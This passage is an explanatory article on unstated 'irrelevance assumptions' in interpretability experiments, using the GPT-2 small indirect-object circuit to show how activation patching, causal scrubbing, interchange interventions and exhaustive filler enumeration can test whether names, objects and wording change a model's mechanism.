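# Unverified irrelevance assumptions in interpretability experiments: how to test them and what happens when they fail

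## What an irrelevance assumption is and where experiments make one

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers in this field try to work out which internal parts of a language model, a network that predicts the next piece of a text, do a particular job. They nearly always begin by writing a set of prompts. The study is about some properties of those prompts, but the researcher also has to choose the others, such as whose names appear, what object changes hands, and how the sentence opens. The researcher then proceeds as though these other properties made no difference to the mechanism. That premise is an irrelevance assumption, and researchers usually leave it unstated.

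*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) illustrates such assumptions. It studies how GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The sensible next word is "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject, which appears twice. Across 100,000 prompts for this indirect-object task (IOI), the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) calls the circuit found in that study the most studied language-model circuit in the literature. Later papers, including *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), reuse the original study's sentences and word lists, so they tend to share its assumptions.

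### The experiment, step by step

Wang and colleagues generated 100,000 sentences from templates, which are sentence frames with slots, such as "After [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE], [B] gave a [OBJECT] to". A program filled each slot with a word, called a filler. B is the subject and A is the answer. Each template comes in two name orders, BABA (shown here) and ABBA, which swaps the first two names.

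To measure performance they used the logit difference. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one) a score, the logit, and a higher logit means a more probable next token. For the Mary and John sentence,

logit difference = logit("Mary") − logit("John").

A positive logit difference means that the model gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. The average was 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The logit difference compares only these two names. The right name's average probability was only 49%, so the measure leaves out about half of the probability, which went to other words.

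Finding the parts responsible requires an intervention. An activation is the list of numbers that a component of the model outputs while it processes a prompt, and activation patching replaces one activation with another taken from a different prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. The experimenter runs the model on one prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on a second prompt while overwriting one component's activation with the saved one. The experimenter measures how much the output changes, then repeats the process for the next component. If the output changes a lot, the component carries something that differs between the two prompts. For example, patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" locates the components that process the landmark, but not those that detect that the sentence is in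 English, because both prompts are in English.

Wang and colleagues patched from a corrupted prompt with three unrelated names, along the lines of "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". No name repeats, so there is no right answer to find. They worked backwards from the output, and the components they patched were attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another. GPT-2 small has 144 of these. The result was a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that is supposed to carry out the task, with 26 heads in it. Wang and colleagues summarise what it does as a three-step algorithm:

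1. Find all the names in the sentence so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Drop any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

The main groups of heads match these steps fairly closely. Duplicate token heads are active at the second "John" and signal that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads pass that signal to the end of the prompt, where it makes the name mover heads attend less to "John". The name movers then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Two other groups are negative name movers, which lower the logit of the name they attend to, and backup name movers, which do little until the regular ones are disabled. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the regular name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

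How good is the circuit as an account of the model? The usual yardstick is faithfulness, meaning how much of the full model's behaviour remains when everything outside the circuit is replaced. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over corrupted prompts, and compared the means:

faithfulness = average logit difference of the circuit ÷ average logit difference of the full model.

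The circuit scores 3.10 and the model scores 3.56, so the ratio is 87%. Many later papers first subtract the score of an empty circuit from both numbers, so that 0 means the circuit does no better than an empty one and 1 means it matches the model. Scores from the two formulas are not directly comparable.

### What the researchers took to be inert

The three-step algorithm refers only to names and repetition. Wang and colleagues treated every other property of the prompts as irrelevant, and they had a decent reason for each choice.

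They drew the names at random from a list of 100 English first names, each one token long. Names of equal length keep the prompts aligned. If one name took up three tokens and another took up one, an average over prompts would mix activations from different places in the sentence. Drawing at random guards against mistaking a quirk of "Mary" for a rule about names. The procedure still assumes that the model handles every name on the list in the same way, and anyone who applies the circuit to longer or rarer names assumes that the model handles those in the same way too. The first assumption is already doubtful, because ronakrm found in *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* that the logit difference averages almost zero when the subject is Lisa and the answer is Katie.

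Places and objects came from a hand-made list of 20 common words. A sentence about giving needs an object, but the algorithm doesn't depend on which one, and choosing it at random keeps any single word from dominating. A version of the dataset that later studies adopted has only eight objects: ring, kiss, bone, basketball, computer, necklace, drink and snack. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) searched for the prompts on which the circuit and the model differ most, and the worst cases tended to involve a kiss or a necklace. This is evidence that the object affects the model's output in ways the circuit leaves out. It is weaker evidence that the object affects the choice between Mary and John, because the measure compares the entire distribution over next words, and some of the difference may concern words other than the two names.

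Wang and colleagues treated the wording of their 15 templates as relevant in one respect and irrelevant in another. They computed the replacement averages separately for each template, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in the next. They still reported one circuit for all 15. Using many wordings is sensible, since a circuit found on a single sentence might apply only to that sentence, but pooling the results assumes that the wordings share a mechanism.

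Averaging over a dataset relies on all these assumptions at once. The main results are means over the whole dataset because a result from one prompt could reflect noise. A mean describes the individual prompts only if the prompts are alike in the relevant way. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) makes this point about the automated methods that have since replaced much of the manual work. These methods score every connection in the model on every example, average the scores and keep the top-ranked connections, so they return one circuit whether or not the examples share a mechanism.

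To show what can go wrong, the researchers mixed two clearly different tasks, adding numbers and recalling which object is in which box. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the circuit found on addition alone had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on boxes. The circuit found on boxes alone scored 0.60 on boxes and 0.12 on addition, so neither circuit explained the other's task. Yet a single circuit found on a half-and-half mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Of its connections, 15% belonged only to the addition circuit, 55% only to the box circuit and 28% to both. The faithfulness score did not reveal that this circuit combined two mechanisms. The researchers knew about the mixture because they had made it, but if all the prompts had looked like the same task, nobody would have known to check for one.

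Wang and colleagues deliberately used three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt. If they had averaged over ordinary indirect-object prompts instead, the averages would still have contained the information that some name repeats, which is half of the solution. When they patched a head, they took the new activation from a prompt with the same place, object and wording, which isolates the effect of the names.

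Patching between prompts that differ only in the names isolates the effect of the names, but it hides the effect of everything the prompts share. Suppose a head reads the word "drink" and pushes the model towards one of the names. Because "drink" is in both prompts, the head's output is the same in both runs, and patching it changes nothing, however much the head matters. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that the object is irrelevant, since it would give the same result if the object were relevant.

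### The assumption, stated precisely

To make an irrelevance assumption is to assume that, within some range of prompts, a property of the prompt doesn't affect the mechanism a model uses to reach its answer. This means that for any two prompts in the range that differ only in that property, the same components produce the answer, they pass on the same kind of information, and their effects are about the same size.

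The answers may differ, but the model has to reach them by the same method. If "Alice" replaces "Mary" throughout, the right completion becomes "Alice", but the method must still be "copy the name that occurs once".

The range of inputs over which a property is assumed irrelevant deserves as much attention as the property itself. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching results are evidence only about the distribution of prompts that produced them. Someone who reports only that certain heads matter on average over 15 templates and 100 names has assumed little. A reader makes an irrelevance assumption by taking the average to describe each prompt in the dataset, or by applying the circuit to prompts outside it. Titles and abstracts encourage both readings. It would be odd for researchers to reject both entirely, but they need to know which one the evidence supports.

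An irrelevance assumption can fail in three ways, and they call for different evidence.

- Changed behaviour: the model's output changes. With some names the logit difference shrinks or turns negative, and the model picks the wrong person. Running the model and reading its scores is enough to find this.
- Changed effect size: the same components are at work, but a given one matters more for some prompts than for others. A head that accounts for most of the logit difference with one object might account for a quarter of it with another. Finding this takes patching, broken down by filler.
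- Changed mechanism: different components do the work, or the same components do it with different information. Finding this takes a separate circuit for each kind of prompt, or a trace of what the components pass to one another.

### How a good average hides all three

In this invented example, a researcher has 100 prompts and a proposed circuit whose most important head is H. The numbers are average logit differences for each group of prompts.

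| Prompts | Number | Full model | Circuit alone | Drop without head H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| An unlucky pair of names | 10 | −1 | 4 | 3 |
| An unusual object | 10 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| A different opening | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.5 |

In the bottom row, the circuit's faithfulness is 100% and head H clearly matters, but this total hides problems in the other rows. In the second row, the model gets the answer wrong and the circuit gets it right (changed behaviour). In the third, other heads in the circuit have taken over most of H's share (changed effect size). In the fourth, the circuit contributes nothing, because heads outside it produce the whole effect (changed mechanism). Faithfulness still comes to 100% because the circuit scores 5 too high on one group of ten prompts and 5 too low on another.

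Computing the percentage for each group before averaging lowers faithfulness in this example from 100% to 40%. The order would make no difference if every prompt gave the same ratio, so a gap between the two results is a warning that the ratio varies. Miller and colleagues tried both orders on the published indirect-object circuit and got substantially different answers, with the prompt-by-prompt average higher. They also found that faithfulness varied widely between prompts, with an interquartile range of up to 50%, and concluded that the circuit is faithful on average but not for many single prompts. These results don't show which kind of failure is responsible. Some of the most extreme percentages, which run to tens of thousands, could come from dividing by a logit difference close to zero.

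*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) split the prompts by whether GPT-2 small answers correctly, and measured how often the published circuit gives the same answer as the model. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.956 by the formula that subtracts an empty circuit. It agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts that the model gets right, but on only 15.2% of those that it gets wrong. Errors are rare, 884 in 100,000, so they barely affect the average. But on most of them the circuit describes the model poorly, because it still answers Mary where the model answers John.

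A model can make errors without using a different mechanism. In the invented table, head H works exactly as usual on the names that produce errors, but a bias elsewhere in the model outweighs its effect. A circuit can also fail simply because its input is poor.

The result from Zhang and colleagues in GPT-2 small lies somewhere in between. They added heads back to the circuit, at particular positions, until it reproduced 75.1% of the errors in a fresh test set, and then studied the 137 errors that the added heads had let it reproduce. Replacing the information drawn from the object word with what "snack" would have supplied restored the right name in 107 of them. So the object did affect the answer on those prompts, but largely through heads that Wang and colleagues had already identified. When Zhang and colleagues fed just the altered signal from the S-inhibition heads into the original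 circuit's name movers, the circuit reproduced 120 of the 137 wrong answers. Whether that counts as a changed mechanism depends on the original claim. The result is compatible with the claim that these heads choose the name, but not with the claim that they choose it by repetition alone. The 137 prompts are also a selected group, since they include only errors that the enlarged circuit could reproduce, and it failed to reproduce 56 of the 225 errors in that test set.

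The inference also fails in the other direction, because a model can produce similar outputs through different mechanisms. When the usual name mover heads in GPT-2 small are disabled, the backup name movers can do the copying and keep the logit difference nearly the same. The mechanism can also vary when no heads are disabled. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced only prompts that the model answers correctly, and found that one of the main name movers receives markedly different signals when the names appear in ABBA order than in BABA order.

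## Stating the assumption as a claim that an intervention can refute

The first step in testing an irrelevance assumption is to write it down. The researcher takes the sentence that states the study's conclusion, lists every property of the prompts that the sentence doesn't mention, and writes "the mechanism is unchanged when X varies" for each one. For the three-step algorithm of the indirect-object study, which mentions only names and repetition, the list might begin like this:

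| Property | The mechanism is unchanged when... | Prompts to swap between |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the names | any two names on the list replace Mary and John | "Mary and John ... John" and "Alice and Bob ... Bob" |
| Order of the names | the answer comes second instead of first | "Mary and John ... John" and "John and Mary ... John" |
| Object | any object on the list replaces the drink | "gave a drink to" and "gave a bone to" |
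| Text before the names | an extra phrase pushes the names further along | "When Mary ..." and "After a long day, when Mary ..." |

The irrelevance assumption also covers properties outside the template's slots. *How to Think About Activation Patching* lists several other circuits that are probably active on the same prompts, including ones that assemble names that span several tokens, detect English text, and encode how common each word is. None of these properties appear in the three-step algorithm either.

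Any list of properties to test will be incomplete, but researchers can search for properties it leaves out. *Input Swap Graphs* describes patching one head between every pair of prompts in a dataset, then grouping the prompts that can replace one another without much change in the output. The researcher then looks for what the prompts in each group have in common. In GPT-2 small, this revealed a head whose groups matched the gender of the subject, a property that had no obvious use in the task and that nobody had set out to test. The method takes a lot of compute, since a hundred prompts require about ten thousand runs.

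"Mechanism" still needs a measurable definition. If a property doesn't affect what a component passes on, then replacing the component's activation with one from a prompt that differs only in that property should not change the output. Two formal tests build on this idea.

### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing* (Chan et al., Redwood Research, 2022) describes how to test a whole explanation at once. The researcher draws one diagram of the model's computation and a simpler one of the proposed explanation, then matches each part of the explanation to a component of the model. Each match is a claim that the component's activation represents a particular property of the prompt. Components without a match count as unimportant.

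The test makes every replacement that ought to be harmless if the explanation is right:

1. Pick a prompt at random from the dataset. This is the reference prompt, and its answer is the one that counts as correct.
2. Start at the output. For each component that feeds into it and has a place in the explanation, draw a random prompt that agrees with the reference prompt on the property that the component supposedly represents. Everything else about the new prompt is free to differ.
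3. For the components that feed into the output but have no place in the explanation, draw one prompt completely at random and use its activations.
4. Treat each prompt from step 2 as the new reference prompt for its component, and repeat the process one stage further back, until it reaches the input text.
5. Compute the output from this patchwork of activations, score it, and average over many reference prompts.

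Suppose the explanation is that a name mover's activation represents only the answer. If the reference prompt is the Mary and John sentence, the researcher could replace the name mover's activation with its activation on "While Mary and Tom were working at the office, Tom gave a ring to". The two prompts have the same answer but differ in subject, place, object and wording, so this replacement relies on four irrelevance assumptions. If the score drops, the explanation is wrong somewhere, but the researcher can't tell where from the drop alone. The researcher can then rerun the test with prompts that also share one more property, such as the object. A large rise in the score would suggest that the object mattered.

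Redwood Research uses activations from real prompts instead of the simpler zeros or averages because the claim under test is about information. A component might be essential to the model and still carry nothing relevant about the prompt. Setting its activation to zero tests only whether the model can do without the component. An activation from a random prompt keeps the usual range of values and breaks only the link with the current prompt.

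The result is usually a percentage:

recovered performance = (scrubbed − baseline) ÷ (full − baseline)

Here "full" is the average score of the intact model, "scrubbed" is the average score after the replacements, and "baseline" is the score when the output is unrelated to the prompt. Redwood Research obtained the baseline by shuffling the correct answers among the prompts. A result of 100% means the replacements left the average score unchanged, and 0% means the scrubbed model did no better than the baseline.

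Redwood Research tried the method on a small model that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. Two partial explanations recovered 88% and 84% of the model's performance, and the most detailed one recovered 72%. Such a drop is normal because a more specific explanation permits more replacements and so has more chances to fail. The method also helped the researchers improve their explanation of induction, in which a two-layer model continues a sequence it has seen before. Their first version recovered only 35% of the performance. They then let information flow along extra paths, partly so that the model could match three consecutive tokens instead of one, and recovered 86%.

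It is unclear what percentage counts as good. In the parenthesis experiment, the explanation that recovered 72% left the model with a loss of 1.22 (loss measures error, so lower is better). A model that ignored its input and always gave the same well-chosen probability would have had a loss of about 0.57. The 72% looks high because the baseline pairs the model's answers with the wrong prompts, which gives a confident model a very high loss. One of the method's developers later wrote that they had been wrong to think they knew how to interpret these numbers.

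### Interchange interventions

Causal scrubbing checks that the output stays the same when it should, and an interchange intervention can also check that it changes in the right way when it should. Interchange interventions belong to the theory of causal abstraction, which treats a simple program as an accurate summary of a network if interventions on the two have matching effects. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025) brings activation patching and causal scrubbing into the same framework.

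The procedure for a single variable goes as follows:

1. Write the hypothesis as a small program with named variables, and choose the activations that supposedly hold one of them.
2. Choose two prompts, a base and a source.
3. Run the program on the base prompt, but give the variable the value that it takes on the source prompt. Note the program's answer.
4. Run the model on the base prompt, but overwrite the chosen activations with those from the source prompt. Note the model's answer.
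5. Repeat for many pairs, and count how often the two answers agree.

To test an irrelevance assumption this way, the researcher needs some pairs of prompts that differ only in the supposedly irrelevant property, so that the program's answer stays the same, and others that differ in the property the variable is supposed to represent, so that the answer changes. Without the second kind, a component that does nothing would pass the test, because swapping its activation never changes the output.

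The test is still in use. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition in which one track scored methods for locating variables by whether an intervention changed the model's behaviour as expected. Neither test is strictly harder to pass, since each accepts some hypotheses that the other rejects.

Deciding which activations to swap is difficult in practice. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that researchers who test the wrong matches between program and network may miss a structure that is there. Later methods therefore search for the match automatically. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for directions in a component's activation, which are fixed weighted combinations of its numbers. It adjusts these directions by gradient descent until swapping along them has the desired effect on the output.

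### A worked example: position or identity?

In the Mary and John sentence, the S-inhibition heads send a signal that makes the name movers attend less to "John". The signal could do this in at least two ways. It could carry the position of the earlier "John", so that the name movers attend less to whichever name is there, or it could carry the identity of the name, so that they attend less to "John" wherever it appears. Suppose a researcher claims that the signal carries position and not identity. This claim includes the irrelevance assumption that the signal stays the same when the repeated name changes.

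The base prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Three source prompts give useful comparisons:

- "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Bob gave a drink to" has the repeated name in the same position, but the name is different.
- "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" has the same repeated name in the opposite position.
- "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" changes both.

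Wang and colleagues ran this experiment on sets of prompts like these, replacing the output of all the S-inhibition heads together. The table compares their average logit differences with those expected under each simple hypothesis if this signal alone distinguished the two names.

| Source of the S-inhibition signal | If only position matters | If only identity matters | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
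| Original prompt | no change | no change | 3.55 |
| Same position, unrelated name | no change | falls to about 0 | 2.45 |
| Opposite position, same name | reverses | no change | −0.99 |
| Opposite position, other name | reverses | reverses | −3.16 |

The last row can't separate the hypotheses, because both predict the same result. The middle rows count against both. An unrelated name lowers the logit difference by about a third, which it shouldn't do if identity is irrelevant. Moving the same name to the opposite position makes the logit difference negative, which shouldn't happen if position is irrelevant.

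Wang and colleagues found that a sum of the two effects fits the results well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × identity

The position variable is 1 for the original position and −1 for the opposite one. The identity variable is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. Across six combinations, the formula's average error was 7% of the original logit difference. Position has more than twice the effect of identity, but the claim that identity is irrelevant is false for these heads.

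Reporting only a percentage could have made the claim look better or worse, depending on the baseline. With the unrelated name, the logit difference is 2.45 out of 3.55, which is 69% if the baseline is zero. If the baseline is the fully reversed signal, −3.16, the result is (2.45 + 3.16) ÷ (3.55 + 3.16), or 84%. Both baselines are defensible, so a recovered percentage means little unless the reader knows which one the researcher used.

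The claim is much closer to true one stage earlier in the circuit. The S-inhibition heads receive their signal from the duplicate token heads and from induction heads, which also detect the repeated name. When Wang and colleagues altered the position information in the output of these earlier heads, the logit difference dropped by at least 88% of the amount it dropped when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the names but keeping their positions produced less than 8% of that amount. On average, the name's identity is therefore close to irrelevant for the earlier heads. The S-inhibition heads attend strongly to the second "John", so they may pick up the name there, although the experiment doesn't establish that.

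Later work supports the same ranking. In *Input Swap Graphs*, the prompts for one S-inhibition head fell into two groups that matched the order of the names, with partial sub-groups for the subject's name. When all the prompts had the same order, they separated mainly by the subject's name. An experiment that tests only one order would therefore hold position constant and make identity look like the whole signal. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, used DAS to find a single direction that encodes position, and checked its role with experiments that went beyond the effect on the final output.

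### What a passed test can hide

All of these results are averages, which can hide failures on individual inputs. Suppose a researcher scrubs the name-mover explanation on ten pairs of names. The full model has a logit difference of 5.0 on every pair, and the baseline is zero. After scrubbing, the difference is 4.9 on nine pairs and 0.4 on the tenth. The average is 4.45, so the explanation recovers 89% of the performance overall but only 8% on the tenth pair. Without the tenth pair, the result would have been 98%, so the choice and number of names limit which failures the test can find.

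Real results can vary at least as much. Variengien, one of the researchers behind the indirect-object circuit, later applied causal scrubbing to it. The scrubbed model kept 50% of the original logit difference, with a standard deviation of 57 percentage points. A stricter version, which allowed only direct interactions between the circuit's heads, kept 22%, with a standard deviation of 64 points. The circuit's original faithfulness score was 87%. Variengien attributed the difference to harsher replacements and to selecting paths between components instead of whole components, as the original test had done. He suspected that the spread came from different names triggering different structures inside the model, but he hadn't tested this. Some of the spread could also come from the random draws used in scrubbing.

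Errors can cancel in a scrubbing test, as they can in a faithfulness score. Suppose a program adds up a list of numbers but always returns a total that is 2 too high. The last number is always 1 or −1, with equal probability, and someone claims that it is irrelevant. To test the claim, they replace it with the last number from another random list. Half of the time the number stays the same and the error is still 2. A quarter of the time 1 becomes −1 and the error falls to 0, and in the remaining quarter −1 becomes 1 and the error rises to 4. The average error is still 2, so the claim recovers 100% of the performance even though the program uses the last number every time. Checking individual lists would expose the mistake, since half of the outputs change.

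Even a check on every prompt can miss differences between prompts if the measure is too coarse. Suppose a component stores a sum and the model reports only whether the sum is odd or even. Replacing a stored 3 with a 5 doesn't change the output, even though the component stores different values for the two prompts. The logit difference has a similar weakness because it reduces the whole output to one number. In *Input Swap Graphs*, the prompts for one name mover fell into clear groups by answer when measured by the change in the full distribution over next words. The groups were much less distinct when measured by the logit difference.

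Like activation patching, causal scrubbing can't detect the effect of anything that all the prompts share, such as names that are all one token long. Redwood Research notes that it also can't separate two properties that always occur together. Separating them requires prompts in which one occurs without the other.

The "position" in the position signal could mean the place of the earlier "John" counted from the start of the text, its distance from the second "John", or whether it is the first or second name. To test the first possibility, Wang and colleagues took the S-inhibition signal from prompts with longer openings but the same distance between the two occurrences. The logit difference changed only from 3.56 to 3.57, so the place counted from the start appears to be irrelevant. They expected distance to account for most of the signal, but swapping the order of the names also changes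 the distance. Separating the effects of order and distance would take prompts that keep the order and vary the distance.

### When the patch creates the effect

The problem that Makelov and colleagues identified is stranger, because the intervention itself can produce the evidence. It arises when a researcher patches along a direction and leaves the rest of the component's activation alone. If A is the source prompt, B is the base prompt and v is a direction of length 1, then

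patched activation = activation on B + (p<sub>A</sub> − p<sub>B</sub>) × v

where p<sub>A</sub> and p<sub>B</sub> measure how far the two activations extend along v.

A made-up component with two numbers in its activation shows what can go wrong. The first number is 1 on prompt A and −1 on prompt B, so it tracks the position of the repeated name perfectly, but no later component reads it. The second number is 0 on both prompts, but later components read it, and setting it to 1 would make the model switch to the other name. The activations are therefore (1, 0) on A and (−1, 0) on B, and the component has no influence on the choice between the names.

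Replacing the whole activation on B gives (1, 0), and the output stays the same, as expected. Patching only along the diagonal direction, which mixes the two numbers equally, gives (0, 1). The second number is 0 on both prompts, so changing it to 1 activates a dormant pathway that the model doesn't use on either of them, and the model switches to the other name. A researcher who saw only the switch could wrongly conclude that this direction is where the model stores position.

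Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 small. DAS produced a direction in a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, which processes each position in the text separately. Patching along this direction seemed to change the position information, although the layer contributes very little to the circuit. They thought it unlikely that the layer instead contains two representations of position that normally cancel out, because their results suggest that almost any MLP layer between two communicating components would contain such a pair. They also argue that the illusion is less likely in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

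The toy example suggests two checks. The first is to patch the whole component. If that has no effect but patching one direction within it has a large effect, a dormant pathway is a likely explanation. The second is to split the direction into the parts that later components can and can't read, then patch along each separately. In the example, neither patch has an effect, because the prompts differ only in the part that later components can't read. These checks serve a similar purpose to control tasks for probes, which measure how well a probe can score on arbitrary labels.

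An automatic search makes the problem more likely because it scores any direction highly if it changes the output correctly, whether or not the model normally uses that direction. Makelov and colleagues mention *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu and colleagues, 2023) in this connection. That study introduced Boundless DAS, an extension of DAS, and applied it to Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters. Alpaca had to decide whether a price fell between two bounds. Wu and colleagues found that its activations matched a program with two true-or-false variables, one for each bound.

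The study is also an early direct test of an irrelevance assumption, and the assumption held. The match between the variables and the activations remained stable when the researchers changed the inputs and instructions, including when they added irrelevant context, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one wording. This stability is weaker evidence that Alpaca normally uses those directions, since a direction that works through a dormant pathway could be just as stable.

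## Checking every name and object that fills a slot

The patching experiments so far need access to the model's internals, but an easier test needs only its output scores. The researcher runs the model on every combination of fillers, or on a large random sample if there are too many, and then averages the scores separately for each name, each object and so on. If the model treats the fillers alike, these averages will be close together. If one is far from the rest, that filler changes the model's behaviour and the irrelevance assumption has failed.

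### Nine million prompts

For the indirect-object task, researchers can test every possible prompt. The researcher who discovered the Lisa and Katie problem ran GPT-2 small on every prompt that the original BABA templates, names, places and objects can produce. There were about 9 million, roughly what 100 names, 15 wordings, eight places and eight objects would give. The model scored the wrong name above the right one on 1.348% of them, or about 125,000 prompts. Wang and colleagues had found an error rate of 0.7%, but their random sample mixed both name orders, so the two results are compatible.

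To find out whether the errors had a pattern, the researcher split the prompts by one filler at a time, for example into those with Lisa as the subject and those without. The researcher then ranked the splits by the gap between the two groups' averages. Prompts with Lisa as the subject stood out, so the researcher repeated the process within that group.

| Answer, when the subject is Lisa | Average logit difference | Standard deviation |
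|---|---|---|
| Katie | 0.018 | 1.19 |
| Alicia | 0.196 | 1.07 |
| Michelle | 0.206 | 0.94 |
| Samantha | 0.232 | 1.11 |
| Lindsay | 0.276 | 0.94 |
| Everyone except Katie | 1.817 | 1.35 |

With an average this close to zero, the model probably picks Lisa over Katie on about half of their prompts. The other answers in the table do only a little better.

The second round of splitting was necessary because an average for a single name hides differences between its pairs. Each name has almost a hundred partners, so if the logit difference for one pair fell from 3.5 to zero, the average for either name would fall by less than 0.04. The search reached Katie only because Lisa's prompts already had a low average, about 1.8, which is half of what Wang and colleagues measured on their sample. A search like this could miss two names that score well with everyone except each other. Since the scores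 for all 9 million prompts exist, it would be safer to compute an average for every pair directly and correct for the thousands of comparisons.

Prompts with Lisa and Katie explain few of the model's errors. They make up about one in ten thousand prompts, so they account for less than 1% of the errors even if the model fails on all of them. If the scores for all prompts with Lisa as the subject follow a bell curve, the model fails on about 9% of those prompts, and these failures are about 7% of all errors. Removing Lisa from the list of names would therefore leave most of the errors in place.

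The larger models did much better. GPT-2 Medium got 4,143 of the prompts wrong (0.044%) and GPT-2 Large got 5,986 wrong (0.064%). Splitting by the obvious groups showed nothing of interest in either model. The assumption that names don't affect the choice is therefore much safer for these models than for GPT-2 small, at least in terms of behaviour.

The enumeration doesn't show which component fails. The S-inhibition heads might send a weaker signal when the repeated name is Lisa, the name movers might copy Katie poorly, or the model might have a general bias towards "Lisa" unrelated to the circuit. Any of these would produce the same low score. A good score for every name also wouldn't prove that the mechanism is the same for all of them, as the backup name movers show.

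A small pool of fillers can hide the problem. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) used 16 names, seven places and seven objects, and GPT-2 small preferred the right name on every prompt tested. Sixteen names make 240 ordered pairs, compared with 9,900 for 100 names. Munigety also found that the circuit carried over to new names and objects, so the assumption held here, although for a narrow range of fillers. Filtering has a similar effect. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* kept only prompts that the model gets right, which is reasonable for studying how the model succeeds but removes every prompt on which a name or an object made it fail.

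The same breakdown works for a circuit, using the gap between the circuit's output and the model's. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso paired 1,000 prompts with 1,000 replacement prompts and listed the ten pairs with the largest gap. They suggested that romantic objects activate something outside the circuit. Six of the ten pairs do involve a romantic object, a kiss in four and a necklace in two, but the other four involve a basketball. All four kiss pairs also use the same prompt, about Erica and Justin, with different replacement prompts. In all ten pairs a man is giving something to a woman, so the names could be as important as the objects. They report further evidence for the romantic pattern, but a list of worst cases can't establish it, because that requires averaging the gap for each object over many names.

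### The "keys" result

An object can have a much larger effect than any of these names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) tested GPT-2 small on 300 indirect-object prompts, using 29 names, eight objects, eight places and four wordings. By the paper's scoring, the model failed on 61 prompts. It failed on 42 of the 45 prompts where the object was "the keys", and on 19 of the 255 prompts with the other seven objects.

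Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi set out to learn whether anything in the model's activations distinguished failures from successes, not to study keys. They looked with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large set. The autoencoder learns the features without labels, and people or other models then interpret each one from the texts that activate it. They used a public set of 24,576 features for the input to layer 8, two thirds of the way through the model.

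The feature that best separated the two groups had an average activation of 10.28 on the failures and 0.18 on the successes. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, labels it as relating to cryptographic keys. The label suggests that the word "keys" makes the model represent encryption, and that this irrelevant concept disrupts the choice of name. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi had drafted this explanation before they ran three controls to test it.

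As a first control, they removed the feature by subtracting its contribution from the activations at every position in the 45 prompts, then ran the model again. If the feature caused the failures, accuracy should have risen towards the level of the other objects. Instead it fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three right answers to two. This rules out only the simplest version of the explanation. The next nine features on the list separate failures from successes almost as well, so they probably respond to the same word and would remain after one feature was removed. The damage might also happen before layer 8. And the right name could have become more likely without coming first, which a count of right answers would miss.

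The second control compared how well the features and the raw activations predicted failure. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi trained a simple classifier on each and measured its AUC, the chance that it rates a random failure as riskier than a random success. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The raw activations scored 0.929 and the best hundred features 0.927, so the features added no predictive power.

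The top feature alone had an AUC of 0.839. A rule that predicts failure whenever the prompt contains "keys", without using the model's internals, would catch 42 of the 61 failures and wrongly flag three of the 239 successes, for an AUC of 0.838. So the feature predicts failure about as well as the word does, and that ability is no evidence about encryption.

For the third control, they regenerated the prompts with different random seeds, making five sets in total. The failure rate on "keys" ranged from 75.0% to 93.3% and averaged 85.2%, so the effect of the word is not an accident of one sample. The original set had the highest failure rate on "keys" and the lowest overall accuracy, so 85% is a better estimate of the effect than the headline figure of 93%. The cryptographic feature ranked first only in the original set. The features that replaced it had ranked second, third and fifth in that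 set, and nearly tied scores often change places, so this is limited evidence against the feature. It does show that the identity of the top feature carries little information.

The word "keys" clearly changes the model's output, but the controls didn't support the mechanism that seemed to explain this. Anything inside the model that responds to a word associated with failure will also correlate with failure, so it is easy to mistake for a cause. When Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi left out the "keys" prompts, the number of features with a statistically significant link to failure dropped from 146 to 5. Some of that drop comes from having only 19 failures left to analyse, but most of the 146 were probably just responding to "keys".

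### What counted as a failure

The audit has untested assumptions of its own, most importantly about scoring. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi had the model continue each prompt by three tokens and counted a success only if the first word was the right name. A reply that began with "the" or "his" therefore counted as a failure, just like a wrong name.

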